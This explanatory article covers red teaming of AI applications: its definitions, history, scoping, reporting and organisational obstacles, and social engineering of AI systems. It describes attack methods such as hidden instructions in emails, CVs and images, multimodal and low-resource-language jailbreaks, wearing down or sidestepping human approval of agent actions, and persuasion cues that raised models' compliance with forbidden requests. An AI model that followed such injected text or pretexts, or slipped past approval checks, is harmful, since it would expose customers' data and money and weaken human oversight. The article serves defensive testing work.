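# Red teaming AI applications with social engineering, outside specialists, the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS

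## What an AI red-team exercise is

A red-team exercise against an AI application is an authorised, time-limited attempt to make it fail in ways that matter, by imitating attackers or ordinary users. The testers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists or volunteers. They might try to make a chatbot disclose a customer's records or approve a payment against company rules, and they report how they did it so the developer can fix the weakness or limit the damage. The practice came to AI from military planning by way of computer security. It spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments soon wrote it into policy. People who use the term still disagree about what it covers.

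### The parts of an AI application

An AI application is a product built around one or more AI models. For example, an online shop's customer-support assistant is built around a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The shop's developers usually rent or download this model and build ordinary software around it. They also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language to answer questions about orders, be polite, and never refund more than £50 without a human's approval.

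When a customer asks about a late sofa, the software gathers the system prompt, notes saved from the customer's earlier chats (the assistant's memory), and passages from help pages and order records that match the question. Engineers call fetching these passages retrieval-augmented generation. The software joins all of this with the question into one text, and the model continues it with either a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a function such as tracking a parcel or issuing a refund. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. An application that takes actions through tools in this way is an agent. Filters, which may be simple rules or other models, screen the application's inputs and outputs.

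Joining everything into one text creates a security problem that no other part of the design fully removes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the vulnerabilities in such applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. A language model has no such separation, because it processes both the shop's rules and a stranger's email as tokens from which to predict the next one. Labelling the untrusted text helps somewhat, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*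 (2026) states that labels and delimiters are not a hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, state this as a theorem. Suppose an observer sees one of the vectors (lists of numbers) a model uses to represent text, and must say whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate any observer can reach is ½ (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of vectors differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible observer is still wrong one time in twenty. The word "refund" enters the model as the same vector whether the shop or a fraudster wrote it, so the distributions certainly overlap at the input. In later layers, where the model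 has mixed in the surrounding words, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it, and much of their argument depends on that assumption. They add that training on a finite number of examples cannot guarantee the same behaviour across the unlimited ways of encoding one request.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not give the rate at which attacks succeed. It also does not apply where something outside the model makes the decision. For example, if ordinary code checks each refund against the £50 limit, no wording in an email can raise the limit. David C recommends such safeguards and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

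### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. In direct injection, the user types this input, as when a customer words a complaint so that the assistant disregards the refund limit. In indirect injection, the input arrives in content that the model processes for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the application. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect attack is often the application's own user. For example, a hostile seller could plant text in a product review that makes the model send the seller the address of a customer who asks about the product.

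A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or policy forbids. Somebody who persuades the shop's assistant to write malicious software has jailbroken it, even if the shop's instructions never mentioned software. A £75 refund breaks the shop's rule but no safety policy. One message can do both, which is partly why people confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection (Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The 2025 edition places both under "direct prompting attacks", but it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, so the categories still overlap. Knowing whose rule the output broke is useful to a tester because it usually determines who has to fix the problem.

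### From war games to chatbots

A red team was originally a group of one's own people who played the opponent, so that planners would discover their mistakes before a real opponent did. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to *Kriegsspiel*, an early nineteenth-century tabletop war game of the Prussian army, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) instead connects the colour with the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War simulations.

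The US National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their defences. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the exercises widened after the attacks of September 2001 from isolated technical tests to ones that also included physical entry and social engineering, which means deceiving or persuading people into giving access. AI red teaming reached a large public in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to test eight language models in a competition that the White House co-hosted. Their challenges included getting a model to answer a maths problem incorrectly and making it reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that such prompting is more like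 stress testing than what security professionals mean by red teaming, which is emulating a real attack.

### What it is not

Four other activities often go by the same name. The closest is penetration testing, in which security specialists look for exploitable weaknesses in software and networks. A specialist who finds that the shop's order form lets outsiders query the customer database has done penetration testing. A tester who poses as a refund fraudster and tries the chat window, then a doctored email, then the person who approves large refunds is red teaming, because the tester organises the work around an adversary and a goal. The two overlap in practice. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* separates conventional penetration testing from tests of an AI model's resistance to attack, but it also describes a penetration test for agents that includes prompt injection. *From Firewalls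 to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming, which would remove much of the distinction.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Sending the same 500 stored attacks to the assistant every month, to see whether the new version does better than the old, is benchmarking. It becomes red teaming once the attacker uses a failed attempt to design the next one. CAISI, the AI testing centre inside NIST, used both methods in one set of tests. Its staff ran the standard attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for hijacking agents, alongside new attacks they had developed with the UK AI Security Institute through red teaming. Fixed tests become less useful over time because real attackers keep looking for new methods and fit them to a particular target. Organisations disagree about whether a human must do the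 adapting. NVIDIA, the chip maker, lists "manual" among the defining traits of red teaming, while NIST describes automated red teaming in which one model attacks, another defends and a third judges. The automated kind still counts as red teaming because, unlike a benchmark, it adapts to its target.

An audit compares evidence with a stated requirement, for example by checking that the shop deletes chat logs after thirty days, as promised in its privacy policy. Trying to make the assistant repeat another customer's chat is red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from the older literature that staff who mistake a red-team exercise for an audit may share less about possible weaknesses.

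The last activity is expert probing of capabilities, which tests what a model can do. A fraud specialist is probing a capability when measuring how convincing a phishing email the bare model can write, but is red teaming when trying to get the finished assistant, with its filters running, to send such an email to a customer. Companies have not always distinguished the two. Feffer and colleagues found that some early work on Microsoft's Bing Chat was called red teaming although it was closer to open-ended experimentation with what the underlying model could do.

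### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and four co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University argued that "red teaming" had come to cover so many practices that it could reassure regulators while giving them little information. They called the result security theatre, a term critics use for measures that provide the appearance of protection but little of it. They studied six exercises that companies or organisers had made public, covering Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude and the DEF CON competition. They also sorted 104 research papers by risk and method, and read the public comments sent to NIST on how it should guide red teaming.

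The six exercises differed widely. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers reported red teaming for six or seven months before release. Short sessions affected the findings because some testers kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce and neglected harder ones. Organisers published specific examples of harmful output for only half of the exercises. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found.

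Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, where reasonable people disagree about whether an output is harmful, as with hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt solely with consentive risks, such as the leaking of private data, which hardly anyone would accept in any context. A business running a support assistant needs the opposite emphasis, because leaked customer data is one of its main worries.

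The case studies offer limited support for the charge because they are few and early and rest on what companies chose to disclose, as the paper acknowledges. The papers also vary partly because the search included the keyword "jailbreak", which brought in work that is only similar in spirit to red teaming. The comments to NIST are stronger evidence, since even companies with experience of red teaming asked for concrete guidance. The charge is against red teaming as a catch-all answer to every worry about safety, which is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", might suggest. Feffer and colleagues report that in all six cases the exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

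### What later guidance has settled

Much of the guidance since then comes from or refers to two American non-profits, OWASP and MITRE. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a foundation whose contributors publish free advice on software security. Its OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) produces the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks. MITRE runs research centres for the US government and maintains public catalogues of how attackers behave, including ATT&CK for conventional computer systems and ATLAS for attacks on AI. Neither is a regulator, and their documents are binding only where a contract or law adopts them.

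The official American definition of AI red-teaming, in NIST's glossary, is organised testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The definition comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Feffer and colleagues had criticised for not specifying which flaws to look for, who should look or what should happen afterwards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the glossary still uses its wording.

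There is now fair agreement that red teams should test the whole application. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, its implementation, the infrastructure around it and its behaviour while running. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to send attacks through the same interface and filters that customers use, and to repeat them, because an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. Majumdar and colleagues want to go much further. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before development starts, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

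The scope of the term is still disputed. The OWASP AI Exchange covers only security but acknowledges that red teaming can extend further, while CSET wants a shared definition that includes both security and harm from misuse or malfunction. In October 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* found that the field still "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". An international standard may eventually settle the terminology. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a project begun in April 2025, includes definitions in its scope. A companion document that Singapore has proposed would cover benchmarking and red teaming as methods for testing generative AI (SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*).

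A buyer doesn't learn much from a vendor's statement that it red-teamed a product. Feffer and colleagues end their paper with a list of questions whose answers would make such a statement more informative, including which version the testers examined and with which safeguards in place, what threat model they used (who might cause harm, how, and to what), how much time and access they had, and who was responsible for fixing the problems.

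## How an exercise is scoped and run

Most of the work in a red-team exercise comes before and after the attacks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project lists eleven activities, of which testing is the fourth. Setting goals, gathering tools and scheduling come first, and the other seven run from the first report to a retest and a report on that. Organisations divide the decisions differently. For the online shop and its customer-support assistant, an arrangement in line with the OWASP guide and with Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, might look like this:

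| Step | Who decides | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms | The application's owner, with risk managers | Scope statement |
| Write the threat model | The red-team lead, with developers and experts on the harm | Threat model |
| Agree the limits | The owner, with security and legal staff | Rules of engagement |
| Pick the team | The red-team lead | Test plan and schedule |
| Test | The testers, within the rules | Log of every attempt |
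| Report | The red-team lead | Findings with severity ratings |
| Fix | Risk managers choose what to fix or accept; developers make the changes | Record of decisions and fixes |
| Retest | The red team tests; the owner decides on release | Retest report |

In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles, but the person who finds a weakness should not be the only one to decide that the company can accept the risk.

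### Choosing the harms

OWASP advises starting with applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions. An assistant with a refund tool is therefore a much higher priority than a program that sorts incoming email by topic. Risk managers can say how much loss the company will tolerate, and the application's owner knows which failures would do the most damage. The shop might focus on two harms: refunds that break company rules, and disclosure of one customer's details to another.

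Ofcom calls an exercise with a list like this "targeted". In an open-ended exercise, testers explore the system for risks that nobody has listed. Targeted exercises produce results that are easier to interpret, but they can miss harms the planners never considered, so a company with an unfamiliar product may want to run both kinds.

The planners also have to decide whether the exercise will cover attackers, ordinary users or both. The OWASP guide describes a test of a carmaker's Japanese chatbot in which someone asked, in English, about the legal blood-alcohol limit for driving. The chatbot answered with the law of English-speaking countries. A driver in Japan could have relied on that answer, even though nobody had attacked the chatbot.

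### Writing the threat model

The threat model specifies who might cause each harm on the list and how. For the shop, a customer with an ordinary account might send a photograph of a damaged sofa with instructions hidden in the image that get the assistant to pay out more than £50 without a human's approval.

CSET regards the threat model as the central design choice because it determines which tests are fair and what counts as a failure. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the law gives no right to return a sofa bought online. This is not a failure under the refund-fraud threat model, since the company has lost no money, but it is one under a threat model about customers who rely on false legal information. CSET describes two threat models from real exercises that differ in a similar way. In one, attackers hide instructions that make a company's email assistant send them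 private data. In the other, people with no legal training ask a general chatbot for advice and act on a false answer. The two also call for different defences. The email assistant should ignore the hidden instructions, while the chatbot should decline to advise and point to a reputable source.

CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank may give the team lockpicks and rope if it worries about burglars, or personnel files if it worries about smooth talkers. A team that fails with lockpicks learns something about the locks, but not whether an employee would open the vault for a convincing visitor.

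Testing software raises the same problem because its developers have built a threat model into it. CSET's survey covered 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. Garak, from NVIDIA, is convenient but mainly tests for prompt injection, using a fixed set of inputs. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is much more flexible, but testers must supply their own data and code. If the shop ran Garak and found nothing, it would still know little about how the assistant responds to a patient fraudster with a plausible story.

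### Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft's AI Red Team plans and describes its operations in a common format. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) illustrates it with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The system is the assistant, and the actor is whoever the testers imitate, in this case a scammer who sends an email with hidden instructions. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack in increasing detail. Tactics are its stages, techniques are its methods, and procedures are the steps someone else would need to reproduce it. The weakness is whatever makes the attack possible, here the model's difficulty in telling the system's instructions from the user's data. The impact is the result of the attack, here that the assistant shows the user a malicious link, which could install malware or give away data if clicked. The team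 takes its names for tactics and techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can.

The actor in an exercise can be harmless. Microsoft's testers have posed as a scammer who automates fraudulent calls, and as an average user who asks an image generator for a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender. They sent each of these image prompts 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand to look for bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user meets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to extract it. The weakness can also have nothing to do with AI. One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, and a specially made video file could give an attacker access to the company's internal resources.

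The team starts planning from impact, the last element in the scheme, and works backwards, because an operation that starts from attack methods is less likely to produce findings that matter in practice. To identify the impacts, the testers ask what the system can do and where people will use it. A model poses much less risk when it helps with creative writing than when it summarises patients' records. Some attacks also require particular capabilities. For example, a small model may be unable to read instructions encoded as base64 text, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

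For the shop, working backwards would mean starting with £500 leaving the company's account and listing how that could happen. The assistant might issue one large refund or a dozen small ones. It might give a misleading summary to the employee who approves large refunds, or somebody might change the refund policy in the help pages. A team that started with a collection of jailbreaks would probably have tried only to get the one large refund.

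The method requires someone to imagine the impact, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge is often difficult. Their team therefore also explores new capabilities, such as persuasion, before defining the harm precisely.

### Agreeing the rules of engagement

Rules of engagement set out in writing what testers may attack and how, when they must stop and whom they must tell. The OWASP GenAI Security Project groups them into operational guidelines, safety controls and ethical boundaries. The shop's operational guidelines would name the dates, the approved tools and the test environment, perhaps a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a payment system that moves no real money. The safety controls would cover accidents, such as a tester reaching a real customer's record. The tester should then stop, make no copy and phone a named person. The developers also need a way to reverse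 any change. The ethical boundaries would limit what content testers may try to produce and which personal data they may handle.

The law also limits what testers can do. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so testers who got an image generator to produce it could face prosecution. Ofcom repeats a suggestion from Thorn, a child-safety technology organisation, to test separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. A model that can do both could presumably produce abuse material.

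The access testers are given affects what the results mean. In a black-box test, they see only what a customer sees. In a grey-box test, they also have some inside knowledge, such as the system prompt. In an assumed-breach test, they start as if an attacker had already got in, for instance with an employee's password. OWASP's guide recommends considering grey-box and assumed-breach tests for applications that are deeply embedded in a business. These tests reduce the time testers spend learning how the system works, which a real attacker may have months to do. However, a successful attack in these tests does not show that an outsider could have reached the same starting point.

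The shop must also decide whether to warn the staff who monitor its systems. The exercise can't test whether they would notice a real attack if they know about it in advance. If they aren't warned, someone must be on call to tell them that an alarm is part of a test before they shut down the shop.

### The team and the cost

Ofcom recommends a team of software testers, security specialists, experts on the harm in question and engineers who can automate parts of the work. Microsoft no longer considers its own staff sufficient for every subject. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026), it announced a network of outside specialists in particular attacks, languages and technical fields.

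To estimate what an exercise requires, Ofcom described a hypothetical social media service, used mainly by children, that plans to add a chatbot producing text and images. The exercise tests whether the chatbot will generate content that promotes eating disorders. The team consists of an AI specialist, a specialist in the harm and ten technologists. They agree on a definition and create personas, including a child who asks about physical exercise and comes across such content by accident, and a child with an eating disorder who looks for it. They write prompts by hand, use a language model to turn them into 10,000 variations, and run automated classifiers on the chatbot's replies.

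The exercise takes 143 person-days. Assembling the team and setting objectives take 22 of these, developing scenarios 21, running the tests 55, analysis 30 and the report 15. Testing is less than two-fifths of the work, even with 10,000 prompts. Ofcom assumes that this is the service's first exercise and expects later ones to cost less.

The estimate excludes the cost of fixing what the team finds and the cost of computing, which Ofcom expects to be minor for most services. It also excludes retests, although Ofcom recommends repeating the exercise after every major change. It includes no days for the harm specialist while the tests run. That may suit a large automated batch, but it would be a poor plan when testers adapt each message to the last reply, because somebody has to recognise a promising answer when it appears.

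Ofcom found no company that publishes the full cost of a real exercise. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, reportedly at about $100 an hour, which would total $50,000 to $200,000 in fees. Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2. These were general-purpose models with many possible uses, and the shop needs nothing on that scale. Ofcom believes most firms can afford a useful exercise, which might involve one person testing for a handful of harms.

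### Testing the four areas

The shop could begin with one question in each of the four areas that the guide from the OWASP GenAI Security Project covers:

- Model: without the shop's instructions and filters, does the model give worse answers to customers who write in a regional dialect?
- Implementation: if somebody plants a false returns policy among the help pages, does the assistant repeat it to customers?
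- System: if the model's reply contains program code, does any other part of the shop's software run it?
- Runtime: after approving fifty correct refunds, does an employee notice one that is wrong?

Results from one area may not hold in the next. A filter may stop an attack that works on the bare model, so the OWASP guide tells testers to check whether a weakness in the model also appears in the finished application. Serious failures can also occur when the model behaves as intended. At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft Copilot that largely exploited weak search permissions in the surrounding system.

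The test plan also has to set how many times testers repeat each attack. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 54% chance of working at least once in 15 attempts, and about 92% in 50. Fifteen failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that the shop is safe from a fraudster who can keep trying.

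### Simple attacks and what Microsoft has found since

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods use a model's internal values to calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and then search for an input that produces what the attacker wants. The team describes two operations in which testers wrote all the prompts by hand. In the first, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused illegal requests when testers typed them, but often complied when they placed the instructions on an image. In the second, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and extracted private user data.

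Gradient-based methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide. They also target only the model, while the second operation worked by combining weaknesses across the application. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research on 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector. The attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping and stretching logos.

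All this comes from the experience of one company's team, not from a controlled comparison of the two approaches on the same products. It is a good reason for the shop to start with plausible stories and doctored emails, but an application that resists them might still fail against an optimised attack.

These lessons came from over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025 alone. The company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. Most of those releases probably did not get their own red-team operation, although the periods only partly overlap and one operation can cover several products.

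The targets have changed as well. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of exercises against agents in actual use. Testers most consistently exploited weaknesses in human approval, which many companies rely on to keep an agent under control. Some wore down the approver with frequent requests. Others took advantage of designs that did not reliably trigger approval, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In the shop, a tester could ask for a £45 refund on each of five items. Even if ordinary code enforced the £50 limit perfectly, the shop would lose £225 without an employee seeing any of the requests.

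In several exercises, a single outside input led to serious results, such as data theft, with no human involvement after someone started the agent. Microsoft added seven kinds of failure to its earlier list. One is session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious. Tests of the model alone will not reveal failures like these, so Microsoft recommends following whole tasks from beginning to end. To protect the approval step, it recommends fixed rules for when approval is necessary and software-generated summaries of the agent's actual tool requests, because an agent's own description of its next action may be misleading.

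Microsoft describes how often these attacks succeeded only in terms such as "high frequency" and doesn't give the number of exercises or attempts. The shop can use the findings to decide what to test first, but not to estimate how likely its own approval step is to fail.

### Reporting, fixing and retesting

A report should let someone who was not present reproduce each finding and decide what to do about it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project asks for the test case, the evidence, an impact assessment and a specific recommendation. It suggests four severity levels, from critical (needs immediate attention) to low (minor issues to track). For the shop, leaking another customer's address might be rated critical and a rude reply might be rated low.

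Many teams also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated definition of success. Ofcom advises companies to set a threshold above which they will treat the model as unsafe, and to keep open the option of cancelling the release. The threshold is most useful if the company sets it before testing, so that the results can't influence it. Microsoft's team uses AI models to score simple cases but relies on human experts in fields such as medicine. Some testers use more than two grades. ActiveFence, a safety company, distinguishes a refusal from a reply that shows the model did not understand the request. Both are harmless today, but a more capable version of the model might comply with a request that the current one misunderstands.

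At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. They might retrain the model, add a filter or change the surrounding software. After the FFmpeg finding, the product team updated the program and isolated it from the network. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after a long conversation, say of more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users don't behave that way. That is reasonable if the threat model concerns ordinary users, but a fraudster may be willing to send that many messages to gain £500.

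A fix needs a retest because it may not work or may cause a new problem. Ofcom cites a finding by the news-rating company NewsGuard that OpenAI's and Google's chatbots produced as many false narratives as they had five months earlier, although both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. Developers could pass a retest that used only the original wording by blocking that wording, so the testers should vary it. They should also check that honest customers can still get refunds.

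Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds, a process Bullwinkel and colleagues call a break-fix cycle. They suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, may be more effective than a single round. Microsoft has since released RAMPART, which supports repeatable tests of whether a system still meets its safety and security claims. Such tests are closer to benchmarking than to red teaming, but they can catch an old weakness that returns after an update.

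### What gets in the way inside organisations

The sequence above assumes that a company wants to hear about its weaknesses and has time to fix them. To learn what happens in practice, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They found participants through social and professional networks and then through those participants' contacts. Ten worked for technology companies and most of the others for universities. The researchers used two early interviews to refine their questions, and the 15 main interviews that followed lasted 46 minutes on average. They coded the transcripts without a fixed list of themes and grouped 266 codes into 31 categories.

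One obstacle was that red teaming often started only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delay. Ren and colleagues call the result organisational resistance. In one exercise on weather-prediction software, the testers reached the system behind the AI and could pause its sensors. They also generated reports of invented disasters. Managers at first considered using these reports for promotion on social media, but later ordered the testers to stop because they wanted the defenders to win. Another participant's boss had hinted at the same preference by the fifth day of testing.

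A second obstacle was that organisations did only enough to avoid a regulator's attention, which the study calls organisational mediocracy. One participant had to check whether a government chatbot would produce any of four to five thousand restricted terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst. The teams were often weak as well. In one project six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

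The third obstacle, organisational inertia, came from familiarity. Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults where the developers had already built defences. One manager told testers to avoid any attack documented online because the engineers would already have fixed it, which is the kind of assumption a red team exists partly to check.

The study cannot show how common these problems are. The sample is small, more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and the researchers left out people whose work did not concern harm to users. The accounts come mostly from testers, who may see a dispute over a release date differently from the managers responsible for it. The lists of restricted terms also reflect Chinese rules on online content. The problem of late testing probably extends well beyond China, because in any country a fix becomes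 more expensive as the release approaches. Experts also told Ofcom that some firms skip the fixes because they are eager to deploy.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, as well as research with the people who will use the product. Starting earlier should reduce resistance, since developers can change a design more easily before they have built it. But it also puts testers in closer contact with developers, and the researchers attribute inertia to that contact. To counter this, they suggest involving people from outside the organisation.

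## Social engineering aimed at an AI system

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a target into granting access, revealing information or doing something else it should not. Until recently the target was always a person. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) cites Federal Trade Commission figures of $3.5 billion in reported US losses to imposter scams in 2025. Now that companies let AI applications issue refunds and reset passwords, a fraudster can tell the application the same lies. A red team can try this before fraudsters do with a social-engineering probe, a test in which the tester uses a false identity, a pretext or persuasion to try to get an AI system to disclose or do something it should not.

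### Who deceives whom

A person may deceive an AI system, for example by posing as a customer's husband and asking a shop's AI assistant where her parcel is going. A red team tests for this by checking what the application disclosed or did.

A person may also use AI to deceive other people. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's testers built an automated scam caller. The testers wrote a prompt that assured a leading language model that nobody would be harmed and gave it persuasion tactics. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so it could talk to victims in a natural-sounding voice. Microsoft classified the weakness as insufficient safety training and the impact as financial loss or identity theft. The operation showed that a scammer could build such a system from readily available parts, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figures on how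 many people would believe it. Measuring that would require human participants, whereas a test of the shop's assistant requires only the assistant and its logs. The testers also had to deceive the model before it would help deceive people, so one operation can involve both kinds of deception.

Finally, one AI agent may deceive another. Suppose a courier company's agent tells the shop's assistant that a manager has approved compensation for a lost parcel, when no manager has. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, uses "synthetic social engineering" for any social engineering attempt on an AI system, whether the sender is a person, a script or an agent. The sender must have a harmful aim, misrepresent something that matters to the task, and rely on a social cue such as credibility or obligation. The term therefore excludes a courier's agent that is simply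 wrong about the approval. Boots calls an attempt agent-to-agent only if the sending agent writes or adapts the deception itself, not if it just passes on a lie written by a person.

### When the request looks ordinary

Social engineering overlaps with prompt injection and jailbreaks. The courier's false claim is also a prompt injection if it comes with an instruction to ignore the shop's limit and pay at once. Someone who poses as a doctor to get forbidden drug information is using social engineering to jailbreak the system.

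Many social engineering attempts contain no hostile instructions or forbidden topics. For example, a customer who has moved house may ask a shop's AI assistant to change the delivery address on an order. This is a routine request that the shop wants the assistant to carry out. A thief who has found someone else's order number can send exactly the same words. A content filter will not catch the thief, because only the sender's identity makes the request harmful.

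*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, also separates these threats by cause. It traces indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks mainly to the failure to keep instructions apart from data, and places social engineering among the threats that arise when agents interact. If this is right, a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still send the parcel to the thief, because customers are supposed to give the assistant instructions.

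### How the deception works

Much of the theory comes from research on human victims. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) lists principles that Ferreira and Teles compiled from earlier work. People tend to obey an apparent authority, so a fraudulent email may carry a bank's name in its subject line. They also tend to do what they believe most others are doing, and to feel bound by an earlier commitment or favour.

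Most social engineering attempts on an AI application begin with a claimed identity. The shop's assistant receives text, so an order number in the chat shows only that the writer has the number. An attacker who also mentions a recent purchase sounds more like the real customer, but may have found that information in a stolen email. An attacker can also claim authority through a role. Someone who claims to work in the shop's fraud department, for example, may seem to have permission for what they request.

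A pretext is a story that makes a request seem reasonable. An effective one often explains why the usual proof is missing, for example by saying that the phone that receives security codes was lost. Urgency gives a reason not to wait for another check. It works on people partly by leaving them less time to think. A model doesn't face that time pressure, but it may still respond to urgency because the story makes a delay look more harmful than a mistake.

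Attackers can also start with a trivial request and ask for more after each success. An agent that judges each request separately may never consider the combined effect, and the attacker can cite the agent's earlier cooperation as a reason to continue.

It is not clear why such cues affect models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours. Training on human ratings, which reward polite and cooperative replies, may strengthen the tendency. They consider this explanation the most plausible, but not established. Boots assumes no human-like psychology and measures only whether adding a cue changes what the agent does. A red team can do the same, because the shop loses its £500 whatever the explanation.

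### Persuasion and forbidden requests

Meincke and colleagues tested whether classic persuasion makes models more likely to grant requests they should refuse. They asked three models that reason in writing before they reply (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make a regulated substance. The study used seven persuasion principles from *Influence*, a book by Robert Cialdini, one of its co-authors. For each principle, the researchers wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, only one of which used the principle. In the authority pair, the question came from a renowned scientist in one prompt and a stranger in the other.

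The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, principle, prompt and substance. They tested six substances and ran 126,000 conversations in total. An AI judge graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Cue in the persuasive version | Control | With the cue |
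|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already granted a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The user belongs to the same group or family | 23% | 45% |

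Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. In the commitment test, the model may simply have continued the pattern of the conversation, since only the persuasive version included an earlier exchange in which the model answered a milder question.

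The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, because a cue cannot change the result at either extreme. The 35.3% baseline therefore does not measure how often these models explain drug synthesis in general. The increase of 16 percentage points is more informative, but it also applies only to borderline requests.

A model should refuse these requests whoever makes them, so the experiment measures how much persuasion weakens a model's adherence to a rule. The shop's assistant has a different problem with the thief, because it is allowed to change an address if the customer is genuine.

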